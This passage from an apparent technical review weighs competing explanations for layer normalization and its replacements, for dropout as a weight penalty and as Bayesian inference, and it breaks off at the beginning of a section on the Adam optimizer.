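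The best-supported account also can't explain the result that made the method famous. The 2015 Inception network had no skip connections, and so no residual branches to shrink, but batch normalization still cut its training steps by more than half. Larger learning rates probably explain much of the additional speed-up, since the original network diverged at five times its usual rate. They can't explain the whole speed-up, because the network also trained faster when Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalization and changed nothing else.

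## Do transformers need layer normalization for the reasons given?

Transformers rarely use batch normalization. Most use layer normalization, which computes its mean and variance from the activations for a single input instead of from a batch, or a simpler version called RMSNorm. The inventors of layer normalization justified it partly by internal covariate shift, the explanation that later failed for batch normalization. Researchers have since studied its components separately, replaced it with a simple nonlinear function, and removed it from trained language models.

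### Two formulas

Suppose a layer has $H$ units, and their values for one input are $a_1, \dots, a_H$. In a transformer, the input is one token (a word or part of a word). Layer normalization computes

$$\text{LN}(a)_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $H$ values, and the network learns $g_i$ and $b_i$. RMSNorm skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

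$$\text{RMSNorm}(a)_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i}{\text{RMS}(a)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The table compares them for a layer with four units, with every $g_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$.

| Values | Layer normalization | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46 |
| Multiplied by 10 | No change | No change |
| Increased by 100 | No change | 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03 |

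Rescaling all the values doesn't change the output of either method, but only layer normalization's output also stays the same when a constant is added to every value. If the values already average zero, the two methods give the same result.

In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed the method mainly for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. Batch normalization is awkward there because sequences differ in length and each step needs its own statistics. Layer normalization avoids this problem and works even with a batch size of one. They also gave three reasons it should help training. Fixing the mean and variance within each layer should reduce covariate shift. In a recurrent network, activations tend to grow or shrink at every step until gradients explode or vanish, and normalization removes these changes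 of scale. As with batch normalization, growth in the weights also acts like a lower learning rate.

In the original experiments on layer normalization, a recurrent model that matched images with captions reached its best validation result in 60 percent of the time it took without the method. Batch normalization did better in convolutional image networks. None of the experiments used a transformer, because transformers were not introduced until 2017.

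### Dropping the mean

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that only the rescaling mattered. They argued that subtracting the mean doesn't reduce the variance of activations or gradients, so their method, RMSNorm, leaves out that step. On an English–German translation test, a transformer scored 26.6 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) with layer normalization and 26.8 with RMSNorm. Without normalization, it failed to train. RMSNorm and a variant that uses only some of the activations cut running time by 7 to 64 percent across several kinds of network, but by only 7 to 9 percent for transformers.

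"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" also reports a test that started a recurrent network with weights centred on 0.2 instead of zero. Insensitivity to shifts should be most useful in this case, but layer normalization became very unstable and RMSNorm did better.

These results are good evidence that centring is unnecessary, but they don't show that insensitivity to scale is enough. Zhang and Sennrich also tested dividing by the vector's ordinary length, which is $\sqrt{H}$ times its root mean square. This version is as insensitive to scale as RMSNorm, but it scored 20.7 in a recurrent translation model, compared with 22.4 for RMSNorm and 21.7 for no normalization, so the size of the normalized output evidently matters too.

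*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) later derived conditions under which centring is redundant, so that RMSNorm, which omits centring, can replace layer normalization without changing the model's predictions or the course of training. In the simplest case, a linear layer $Wx$ comes just before the normalization. Subtracting each column's mean from that column of $W$ makes the outputs average zero for every $x$, so centring them has no effect.

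### What the gradients contribute

Changing one activation also changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the gradient normally accounts for this. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, tested a variant called DetachNorm, which computes the same outputs but treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as constants in the gradient. They also tried treating only one of the two as a constant. The table gives BLEU scores for 12-layer transformers, all without the learned $g$ and $b$.

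| Version | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | Diverged | 34.0 | 28.4 |
| Normalization | 28.4 | 35.5 | 31.6 |
| DetachNorm | Diverged | 33.9 | 27.7 |
| Only $\mu$ constant | 28.3 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| Only $\sigma$ constant | Diverged | 34.2 | 29.8 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that normalizing the outputs has little to do with the method's success, and that its effect on the gradients matters more. The first claim is too strong. DetachNorm doesn't give the optimizer the true gradient of the loss, and Ioffe and Szegedy had already seen training diverge when they made the same kind of omission with batch normalization. DetachNorm could therefore fail even if normalized outputs were useful.

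In the last two rows, ignoring $\mu$ in the gradient did almost no harm, but ignoring $\sigma$ did a lot of harm. This agrees with Zhang and Sennrich's finding that scale matters more than centring. Xu and colleagues proved that accounting for $\sigma$ reduces the spread of the gradient's entries. Outside translation, the results were mixed. DetachNorm beat full normalization at parsing sentences, and a 12-layer language model did best with no normalization.

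### Before or after the sublayer

Each transformer layer contains two sublayers: attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward part. The original design, Post-LN, normalizes after adding a sublayer's output to its input, and the later Pre-LN design normalizes before the sublayer:

$$\text{Post-LN: } x \leftarrow \text{LN}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } x \leftarrow x + F(\text{LN}(x)).$$

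Pre-LN transformers also have one final normalization before the output.

Post-LN transformers need warmup, in which the learning rate starts tiny and rises over the first few thousand steps. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Post-LN transformer scored about 34 BLEU on German–English translation with warmup and at most 8.45 without it. In their explanation, layer normalization divides the gradient by roughly the length of its input. In a Pre-LN transformer with $L$ layers, every sublayer adds to the skip path, so the vector that reaches the final normalization is about $\sqrt{L}$ times its starting length. Dividing by that length keeps the gradients small. Post-LN resets the length after every sublayer, so the gradients near the output stay large however deep the network is.

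At the start of training, the gradient of the last feed-forward layer in a transformer with width $d$ and $L$ layers is provably at most of order $d\sqrt{\ln d}$ with Post-LN and $d\sqrt{\ln d / L}$ with Pre-LN. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the gradient is larger, so the measurements matter more. As the network got deeper, the measured gradient stayed at about 1.6 with Post-LN and fell with Pre-LN.

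If large early gradients are the reason for warmup, Pre-LN transformers shouldn't need it, though people had kept using it with them. Xiong and colleagues trained Pre-LN transformers without warmup and matched the Post-LN translation scores. They also pre-trained the language model BERT about 40 percent faster with Pre-LN, using a learning rate that made the Post-LN version diverge.

The explanation therefore passed a test it could have failed, but it may still be wrong about the cause. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later work that attributes Post-LN's instability to an "amplification effect" instead. In this explanation, a Post-LN transformer depends more heavily on its residual branches than a Pre-LN one does, so its output shifts further during training. That would also make Pre-LN more stable, so the success of training without warmup doesn't show which explanation is right.

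### Replacing normalization with a curve

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in trained vision, speech and image-generation models. The points for any one token form a straight line, because layer normalization subtracts the same mean from all the token's values and divides them by the same number. But tokens whose values vary more have flatter lines, and in the deeper layers the lines together form an S-shaped curve like $\tanh$. About 99 percent of the points lie in the nearly straight middle, and the curve squashes the few extreme values. Zhu and his coauthors suggested that this squashing makes normalization indispensable.

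They replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT),

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

which acts on each value separately and computes no statistics. The network learns the single number $\alpha$ along with $\gamma$ and $\beta$. On ImageNet, a standard vision transformer reached 82.5 percent accuracy with DyT and 82.3 percent with layer normalization. LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, finished within 0.01 of the loss they reached with RMSNorm. Results were also about equal for speech and DNA sequences, while the largest image generator did slightly worse.

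Training diverged without the $\tanh$, even with $\alpha$ kept. Two other squashing functions worked nearly as well as $\tanh$, which supports the squashing explanation. But $\alpha$ stayed close to one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs throughout training, so DyT still does part of the rescaling that normalization does.

DyT needed careful tuning of the starting value of $\alpha$ in language models, and it didn't replace batch normalization well in ResNets. SkipInit, which had nearly matched batch normalization in De and Smith's ResNets, reached only 74.1 percent accuracy in the vision transformer, even after a search for a better learning rate. The best-supported explanation of batch normalization therefore didn't yield a good replacement for layer normalization.

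Researchers have since proposed other curves. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that Derf, a function based on the cumulative Gaussian curve, beats both layer normalization and DyT. Models with Derf have higher training loss than normalized models, so Derf's advantage seems to come from better generalization and not from a closer fit to the training data.

In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) found a similar effect that can be harmful. In a GPT-2-style model with 64 million parameters, DyT improved validation loss by 27.3 percent when the model was trained on 1 million tokens, but worsened it by 18.8 percent on 118 million. Verma argues that limiting the size of activations discourages overfitting, which helps only when data are scarce. An ordinary model with heavy dropout matched DyT's loss on the larger dataset, which supports this explanation. But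 a rule that used activations to predict whether DyT would help was right in 75 percent of the cases used to calibrate it, and in only 50 percent of cases at model sizes left out of the calibration. Zhu's LLaMA models were also trained on over 1,000 times more text than Verma's without a comparable penalty, perhaps partly because of the tuning of $\alpha$.

### Removing normalization from a finished model

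Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, started from trained GPT-2 models and replaced the standard deviation $\sigma$, which differs from token to token, with a fixed average, which makes layer normalization linear. Replacing $\sigma$ in every layer at once ruined the model, so they changed one normalization layer at a time and trained briefly after each change. They also added a penalty that encouraged all tokens to have similar standard deviations.

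For GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, removing all layer normalization raised the cross-entropy by about 0.03. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so the model gave the correct token about 3 percent less probability on average. In the smaller models, cross-entropy rose by up to 0.1 on the same filtered test set, and longer training didn't close the gap.

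A component can therefore be important for training but barely needed in the finished model. Zhu's networks diverged without squashing, but Baroni's models work without any at these layers. The S-shaped curves came from finished networks, where normalization is mostly dispensable. Xiong's explanation concerns the first steps of training, so it could be right even though a trained GPT-2 hardly needs normalization.

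Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, showed that normalization isn't necessary for all of training either. Their layers mix ordinary normalization with a fixed rescaling, in proportions $g$ and $1 - g$, and $g$ falls gradually from 1 to 0. In small models trained from scratch on simple stories, phasing out every normalization layer except the final one raised the validation loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent. The largest model had only 30 million parameters, so the method may not work at the scale of modern language models.

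The final normalization layer has a separate function, which is to prevent the length of the last hidden vector from affecting the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Without this layer, a longer vector produces larger logits, so the model can lower its loss just by becoming more confident. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 2 and the only other token has 0, the loss is 0.127, and doubling both logits cuts it to 0.018. Kanavalau and colleagues proved that cross-entropy pushes the length up whenever the correct token has the highest logit. In their experiments, the logits grew rapidly without the final normalization, and a penalty that held the vector near a fixed length largely prevented this.

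They also applied the method to GPT-2 XL. The table compares cross-entropy on the text used for fine-tuning (OpenWebText), on a broader collection called the Pile, and on a version of the Pile without tokens that OpenWebText lacks.

| GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning | OpenWebText | The Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization kept | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| Removed one layer at a time (Baroni) | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |
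| Phased out, final layer kept (Kanavalau) | 2.514 | 2.530 | 2.384 |
| Phased out everywhere (Kanavalau) | 2.531 | 2.650 | 2.400 |

The 130 comes from very few sequences, on which Baroni's model gave high probability to wrong tokens. A model can therefore have a small average loss on familiar text and still fail severely on unusual text. Removing normalization doesn't always cause this failure, since neither of Kanavalau's versions had it.

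### Interpretability without normalization

Layer normalization makes it harder for researchers to trace a model's output to its parts, because each part affects $\sigma$ and so changes the contribution of every other part. *SCALAR* (2025) used DyT in toy language models partly for this reason, since DyT made it computationally feasible to calculate how a layer's outputs depend on its inputs.

Baroni and colleagues used their models to check two common shortcuts. One is direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, adds directly to a token's score, and treats $\sigma$ as fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by an average of 49 percent of the true effect. In the model without normalization, the error was necessarily zero because $\sigma$ is fixed. The 49 percent error matters more to anyone using the technique on ordinary models.

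Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. Researchers had suspected that layer normalization caused many of its errors. But the estimates were no more accurate in the model without normalization, so most of the error probably comes from other nonlinear parts of the transformer.

Models without normalization are easier to analyse in some ways, but they don't work exactly like the originals. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons", which adjust the confidence of the model's predictions through the final normalization. Replacing the activations of the three strongest of these neurons with their averages raised the original model's loss, but had no effect in the model without normalization. That model was also overconfident. Fine-tuning alone weakened these neurons in a control model that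 kept its normalization, so removing normalization wasn't the only reason they weakened. Still, someone who studied only the model without normalization would wrongly conclude that these neurons do nothing in GPT-2.

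## Which explanation of dropout survived?

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step. Its inventors explained it in two ways, as a way to keep units from depending too much on one another and as a way to average many networks with little computation. Theorists later derived it as a penalty on large weights and as approximate Bayesian inference. The penalty explanation has held up best, because it is exact for some simple models and has led to useful predictions, but it fails in deep networks.

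### What the method does

For each training example, the program drops each unit with probability $q$, which means setting the unit's output to zero. It computes the gradient for the remaining network, then makes a fresh random selection for the next example. To keep the average signal the same, it divides the outputs of the remaining units by $1 - q$. With $q = 1/2$, a unit whose output is 3 passes on either 6 or 0. After training, the network uses every unit without any rescaling. (The original version rescaled the weights after training instead, which has the same effect.)

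*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) tested dropout on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropping half of the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110. On ImageNet photographs, dropout in one layer cut the error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 percent.

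The digit networks also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights, and this could have produced some of the gain. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) later compared dropout and the cap on the digits, using the same network and tuning each version separately.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights | 1.62% |
| Cap on weights | 1.35% |
| Dropout and penalty | 1.25% |
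| Dropout and cap | 1.05% |

Dropout helped with either form of weight control, and the cap helped too.

### Co-adaptation and averaging

Hinton and colleagues call units co-adapted when each is useful only in combination with particular others, for example because one corrects another's mistakes. Such combinations can fit the training examples perfectly and then fail on new ones. If dropout may remove any of a unit's partners, the unit has to learn something useful by itself. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one plot that needs all fifty people to play their parts.

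Srivastava and colleagues' main evidence was pictures of what the units had learned. They trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on the digits. With dropout, individual units seemed to detect strokes, edges and spots, while without it most units detected nothing recognisable. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptation and that this is probably the main reason it lowers test error. But the two autoencoders had similar test errors despite the difference in co-adaptation, so this experiment does not support their explanation of why dropout lowers test error.

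The averaging explanation is that dropout might work because the full network acts as an average of its subnetworks, and averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks usually reduces error. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ subnetworks, one for each choice of units to keep. Dropout trains a different subnetwork on each example, and they all share weights. For a network with one hidden layer and the usual output for classification, Hinton and colleagues showed that the full network is exactly an average of its subnetworks, if the average is a geometric mean. The full network then gives the right answer a higher log probability than its subnetworks do on average. But this result doesn't explain why dropout improves on training without it, because it only compares the full network with its own subnetworks.

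In deeper networks, the full network only approximates the average. Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation on the digits by sampling subnetworks and averaging their predictions. It took about 50 samples to match the full network, and further samples improved on it only slightly. So the approximation is good, but this doesn't show whether averaging is what lowers the error.

A variant of dropout raises a problem for both explanations. Instead of dropping units, Srivastava and colleagues multiplied each activation by a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1. The test error was 0.95 percent on MNIST digits, against 1.08 percent for ordinary dropout, and 12.5 percent on CIFAR-10, against 12.6 percent. This version deletes no units, so there are no $2^n$ subnetworks to average. Both explanations can be stretched to cover it, by counting every noisy copy of the network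 as a member of the ensemble or by saying that noisy partners are as unreliable as absent ones, but then they would fit almost any kind of noise that happened to work.

### Dropout as a penalty

In linear regression there is an exact answer. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $\sum_j w_j x_j$ and dropout applies to the inputs. Each input then becomes $\tilde{x}_j$, which equals $x_j/(1-q)$ with probability $1-q$ and is otherwise zero. Its mean is $x_j$ and its variance is $x_j^2\, q/(1-q)$. The expected squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. Since the program drops each input independently, the variances add up:

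$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y - \sum_j w_j \tilde{x}_j\Big)^2 = \Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2.$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss. The second penalizes large weights, much like ridge regression, a standard method that adds $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$ to the loss. Unlike ridge regression, dropout scales the penalty on each weight by the size of the corresponding input.

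If a training example has inputs 1 and 3 and target 5, and the weights are 2 and 1, the model predicts $2 + 3 = 5$, so its ordinary loss is zero. With $q = 1/2$, dropout makes the prediction 0, 4, 6 or 10 with equal probability. The squared errors are 25, 1, 1 and 25, which average 13. The formula also gives $2^2 \times 1^2 + 1^2 \times 3^2 = 13$.

For linear regression, dropout's random deletions are unnecessary. Rescaling the inputs to a common size and running ridge regression gives the same result, and statisticians have understood ridge regression for decades. This is a derivation by equivalence, like the one that links least squares to Gaussian noise, and no assumption needed adjusting to get the answer.

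Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the result to logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p_i$ that example $i$ belongs to a class. Here the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i\sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2.$$

The new factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest when the predicted probability $p_i$ is 1/2 and close to zero when the prediction is confident, with $p_i$ near 0 or 1. An input that is usually zero, such as the count of a rare word in a document, adds to the penalty only in the examples where it appears. If the predictions for those examples are confident, even a large weight on the input adds little to the penalty. Ridge regression, by contrast, penalises a weight according to its size alone. Wager and colleagues therefore predicted that dropout should beat ridge regression when the useful inputs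 are rare.

They tested this on artificial data with 50 useful inputs, each present in 4 percent of examples, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always present. On test examples containing a useful input, dropout was right 73 percent of the time and ridge regression 66 percent. They had designed the data to suit dropout and already knew it did well on documents, so this was not a very risky test.

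Two other results are more impressive. Training with the approximate penalty instead of dropout gave similar results, so in logistic regression the penalty is enough to produce dropout's effect. The penalty also doesn't depend on the labels, and Wager and colleagues realised that they could estimate it more accurately from unlabelled documents. Doing so consistently improved on ordinary dropout, and it beat the best previous result on a benchmark of film reviews. Nothing in the co-adaptation or averaging explanations suggests that unlabelled documents would help.

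The logistic penalty also fits badly with the idea that dropout prevents co-adaptation. Wager and colleagues note that dropout favours rare, informative inputs only if they are "positively co-adapted" with other inputs, so that together they produce a confident prediction. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that the penalty can fall as a weight grows, which never happens in ridge regression. For a single example with two inputs equal to 1, $q = 1/2$ and one weight fixed at 3, raising the other weight from 0 to 1 reduces the exact penalty from 0.30 to 0.19, because the prediction becomes more confident and depends less on either input alone.

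### Where the penalty account breaks down

Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, defined the dropout penalty for any network as the expected loss with dropout minus the loss without it. They then looked for ways this penalty differs from an ordinary penalty on weights.

One of their examples has two inputs, two hidden units that compute $\max(0, z)$, and one output, with every weight equal to 1. For the inputs 1 and $-1$, both hidden units receive zero and the network outputs zero. If the target is 8, the loss is 64. When dropout removes only the second input, the hidden units become active and the output can be 4 or 8. With $q = 1/2$, this reduces the expected loss to 54. The penalty is therefore $-10$, so dropout favors these weights. If the target were 0, the same weights would incur a penalty of 6. In a network with hidden units, the penalty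 can be negative and can depend on the labels, neither of which is possible in linear or logistic regression.

Dropout also differs from a penalty on squared weights in deep networks. Helmbold and Long constructed networks for which the dropout penalty grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the penalty on squared weights grows roughly linearly. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next changes the penalty on squared weights, but not the dropout penalty or the function the network computes.

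Helmbold and Long also found a case in which dropout encourages something like co-adaptation. Suppose a network with two inputs must output 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Without dropout, it could add the inputs and halve the sum, which takes no negative weights. With dropout, the pair (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 0), so the sum can be 4, 2 or 0. If two hidden units instead compute $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, their total is 2 whenever at least one input survives. The second unit contributes only when the first input is dropped, which requires a negative weight on $x_1$. Helmbold and Long proved that, in wide enough networks, every solution that minimises the dropout loss on this task uses negative weights.

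Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, disagreed and argued that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. They studied networks with one hidden layer and applied dropout only to that layer. The output is then a linear function of the units that dropout affects, so the linear formula applies again. The exact penalty is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2\, \hat{a}_j^2,$$

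where $u_j$ holds the outgoing weights of unit $j$ and $\hat{a}_j$ is the typical size of its activation. This penalty can't be negative and doesn't depend on the labels. Helmbold and Long's strange results arise because they also dropped the inputs, and that noise has to pass through a nonlinearity.

Arora and colleagues measured each unit's contribution to the output and called a network co-adapted if a few units contributed nearly everything. In networks trained to tell the digit 4 from the digit 7, higher dropout rates made the contributions more equal and narrowed the gap between training and test error. This supports the co-adaptation explanation if one accepts their definition, but Hinton and colleagues had a different one in mind. Units that contribute equally can still depend on one another, so that losing one makes the others fail. Even networks trained without dropout tended towards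 equal contributions. And since the dropout rate affected both the contributions and the error gap, the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

The penalty explanation has also done well on a quite different problem, predicting how people will rate films from their past ratings. Arora and colleagues showed that dropout there amounts to a known penalty that favours simple patterns in the table of ratings. On 10 million ratings, the typical error of their largest model was 0.772 with dropout and 0.784 without it, even though they stopped training the model without dropout when its error on the test set was lowest.

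### The Bayesian derivation

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. It starts from a prior distribution, updates it on the data to get a posterior, and predicts by averaging over the posterior. This guards against overfitting and shows how uncertain a prediction is. But nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference, a common workaround, chooses a simpler family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior.

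Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, chose a family that matches what dropout already does. To draw a network from one of these distributions, start with fixed weight matrices and set random columns to zero. The fixed matrices are what the search has to find. If $Q(\omega)$ is the resulting distribution over weights $\omega$, finding the member closest to the posterior means minimising

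$$-\int Q(\omega)\,\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega + \text{KL}\big(Q(\omega)\,\Vert\,p(\omega)\big).$$

The first term measures how badly networks drawn from $Q$ fit the training data. Dropout training estimates this term by drawing one random network for each example. The second term measures how much $Q$ differs from the prior $p(\omega)$. For a suitable prior, it is approximately a penalty on squared weights, which practitioners often add anyway. So ordinary dropout training approximately minimises a Bayesian objective. The underlying probabilistic model is a deep Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. The result holds for any depth and any nonlinearity, provided dropout comes before every layer of weights.

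It also suggested a new use for dropout, now called Monte Carlo dropout. The user leaves dropout switched on after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. (For numerical predictions, the theory adds a constant for noise in the data.) This requires no extra computation during training and works on networks already trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that others had already averaged such runs, but using their spread in this way was new. In one demonstration, networks trained on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii had to extrapolate far beyond the data. The standard network confidently predicted a senseless value. With Monte Carlo dropout the prediction was also senseless, but the wide spread of the outputs showed that it was uncertain.

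The derivation contradicts Srivastava and colleagues, who invented dropout and had contrasted it with Bayesian averaging because it gives every subnetwork equal weight, however well each fits the data. They compared the two methods on a small genetics dataset, where a higher score is better. An ordinary network scored 440, dropout 567 and a true Bayesian network 623. Dropout therefore achieved about two-thirds of the Bayesian gain. This is consistent with dropout being a rough approximation of Bayesian averaging, though other ways of reducing overfitting might have achieved as much.

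### Counting the same data twice

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the spread of dropout's predictions doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. They proved that duplicating every training example leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. This is because training minimises the average loss over the examples plus a penalty that doesn't depend on their number, and copying every example doesn't change the average.

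For example, suppose someone takes 10 measurements of a quantity, each with a variance of 1, and their mean is 5. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. If the person counts each measurement 100 times, as if there were 1,000, the standard deviation should fall to $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$.

We can fit the same data with a one-weight network that has a constant input of 1 and a dropout rate of 10 percent. The best weight under the linear formula minimises $(5-w)^2 + w^2/9$, which gives $w = 4.5$. The network then outputs 5 when dropout keeps the input and 0 when it doesn't. The standard deviation of its output is 1.5 whether there are 10 measurements or 1,000. It would be 15 if the mean were 50, and zero if the mean were zero. The spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the mean, but not on the number of measurements.

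Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and copies of old data aren't new evidence, but the one-weight network would behave the same way with 1,000 genuine measurements that averaged 5. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) reports the same two effects in larger, nonlinear networks. The estimated uncertainty didn't change with the amount of training data, and it scaled with the size of the output.

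The usual reply is that the dropout rate should be tuned too. In the example, a rate of about 0.4 percent gives the correct standard deviation for 10 measurements, and a rate of about 0.004 percent does so for 1,000. A later method, Concrete Dropout, tunes the rate automatically. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) explains that it replaces the on-or-off choice with a continuous approximation so that gradient descent can learn the rate. According to *Deep Learning in Wide-field Surveys* (2019), the learned rate falls as the network receives more data, which is the behaviour that the lemma showed was missing. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning improves the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how close it gets.

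Many users tune the dropout rate for something other than uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) chose a rate of 12.5 percent because it gave the most accurate classifications, but there is no reason the most accurate rate should also give the right amount of uncertainty. The choice matters a good deal. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that a rate of 10 percent worked best on CIFAR-10 but did badly on ImageNet, where it used 5 percent instead. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) says that the rate needs tuning for each layer, dataset and amount of data. The Bayesian derivation is supposed to justify the uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't specify the dropout rate, which largely determines them.

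In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) identified a problem that tuning can't fix. However small the dropout rate, the one-weight network outputs only 5 or 0, so if the true value is 5.1, the supposed posterior gives it zero probability. They demonstrated this problem with a ten-weight model whose exact posterior is known. Dropout produced $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible functions, and the true one was not among them. Dropout placed those functions by setting weights to zero, regardless of what the data left uncertain. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout changes the Bayesian model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero, rather than approximating the original model.

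Their test is strict. Any finite collection of networks would fail it, including an ordinary ensemble of separately trained ones, and a set of functions can be useful without containing the exact truth. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a thesis that Gal supervised, Farquhar (2022) argues that people should judge such approximations by how well they support decisions, not by how closely they follow Bayesian doctrine. That is a reasonable defence of Monte Carlo dropout as a tool, but it justifies the method by test results instead of the derivation, and those results have to be collected again for each new kind of data.

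The derivation did give people a reason to look at the spread of a dropout network's outputs, and astronomers were still using that spread in 2026. It also implies that a recurrent network should keep the same units dropped throughout a sequence, because each random draw in the derivation is one complete set of weights, and a recurrent network uses one set for the whole sequence. Neither of the original explanations gives a reason to prefer this over dropping a new selection of units at each step.

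### When dropout stops helping

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same large network on sets of 100 to 50,000 digits, keeping the dropout rates fixed. With 100 or 500 examples, dropout gave no improvement. As they added more data, the gain rose and then declined. On a collection of 200,000 news articles, dropout cut the error rate only from 31.05 to 29.62 percent, and they suggested that overfitting is not a serious problem with so much data. But the gain doesn't depend only on the amount of data, since dropout cut the error from 3.95 to 2.55 percent on 600,000 images of house numbers.

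None of the explanations had predicted that dropout would fail on tiny datasets. Overfitting is worst there, so a method that prevents it should help most. Srivastava and colleagues suggested that the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise, which is plausible, but they devised this explanation to fit a result they already knew.

The decline with plentiful data is easier to explain. Every account that treats dropout as protection against overfitting implies that it helps less when there is less overfitting. The penalty account also implies that dropout at a fixed rate should eventually do harm as the dataset grows. An ordinary ridge penalty stays the same size while the total loss grows with each new example, so its influence fades. The dropout penalty gains a term with every example, so it keeps its influence. In the one-weight network, the best weight is 4.5 however many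 measurements there are, so the prediction stays 10 percent too low. The arithmetic behind the duplicated-data lemma thus also gives a reason to lower the dropout rate, or to stop using dropout, as datasets grow.

This matters most for language models trained on each piece of text only once. Such a model cannot memorise an example before being scored on it, so a permanent penalty would do some harm while protecting against very little. Verma's layer normalization experiments included a small example of this harm, in which heavy dropout raised the loss on the larger dataset about as much as DyT did.

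## Why does Adam beat plain gradient descent?

The Adam optimizer adapts the step size separately for each parameter, whereas SGD applies one learning rate to all of them. Developers train most large language models with Adam or a close variant. Hardly anyone stopped using Adam when researchers found an error in its convergence proof, and researchers have since proposed at least five explanations of why it does better than SGD.

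Adam doesn't always do better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) reports that until about 2018, SGD had a reputation for producing more accurate networks, and researchers used Adam mainly for quick comparisons. Transformer language models needed Adam from the start, and some researchers reported that SGD couldn't train them at all. In these comparisons, SGD normally includes momentum, so it follows a running average of recent gradients instead of just the latest one.

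### The update rule

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined ideas from two earlier optimizers, AdaGrad and RMSProp. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is

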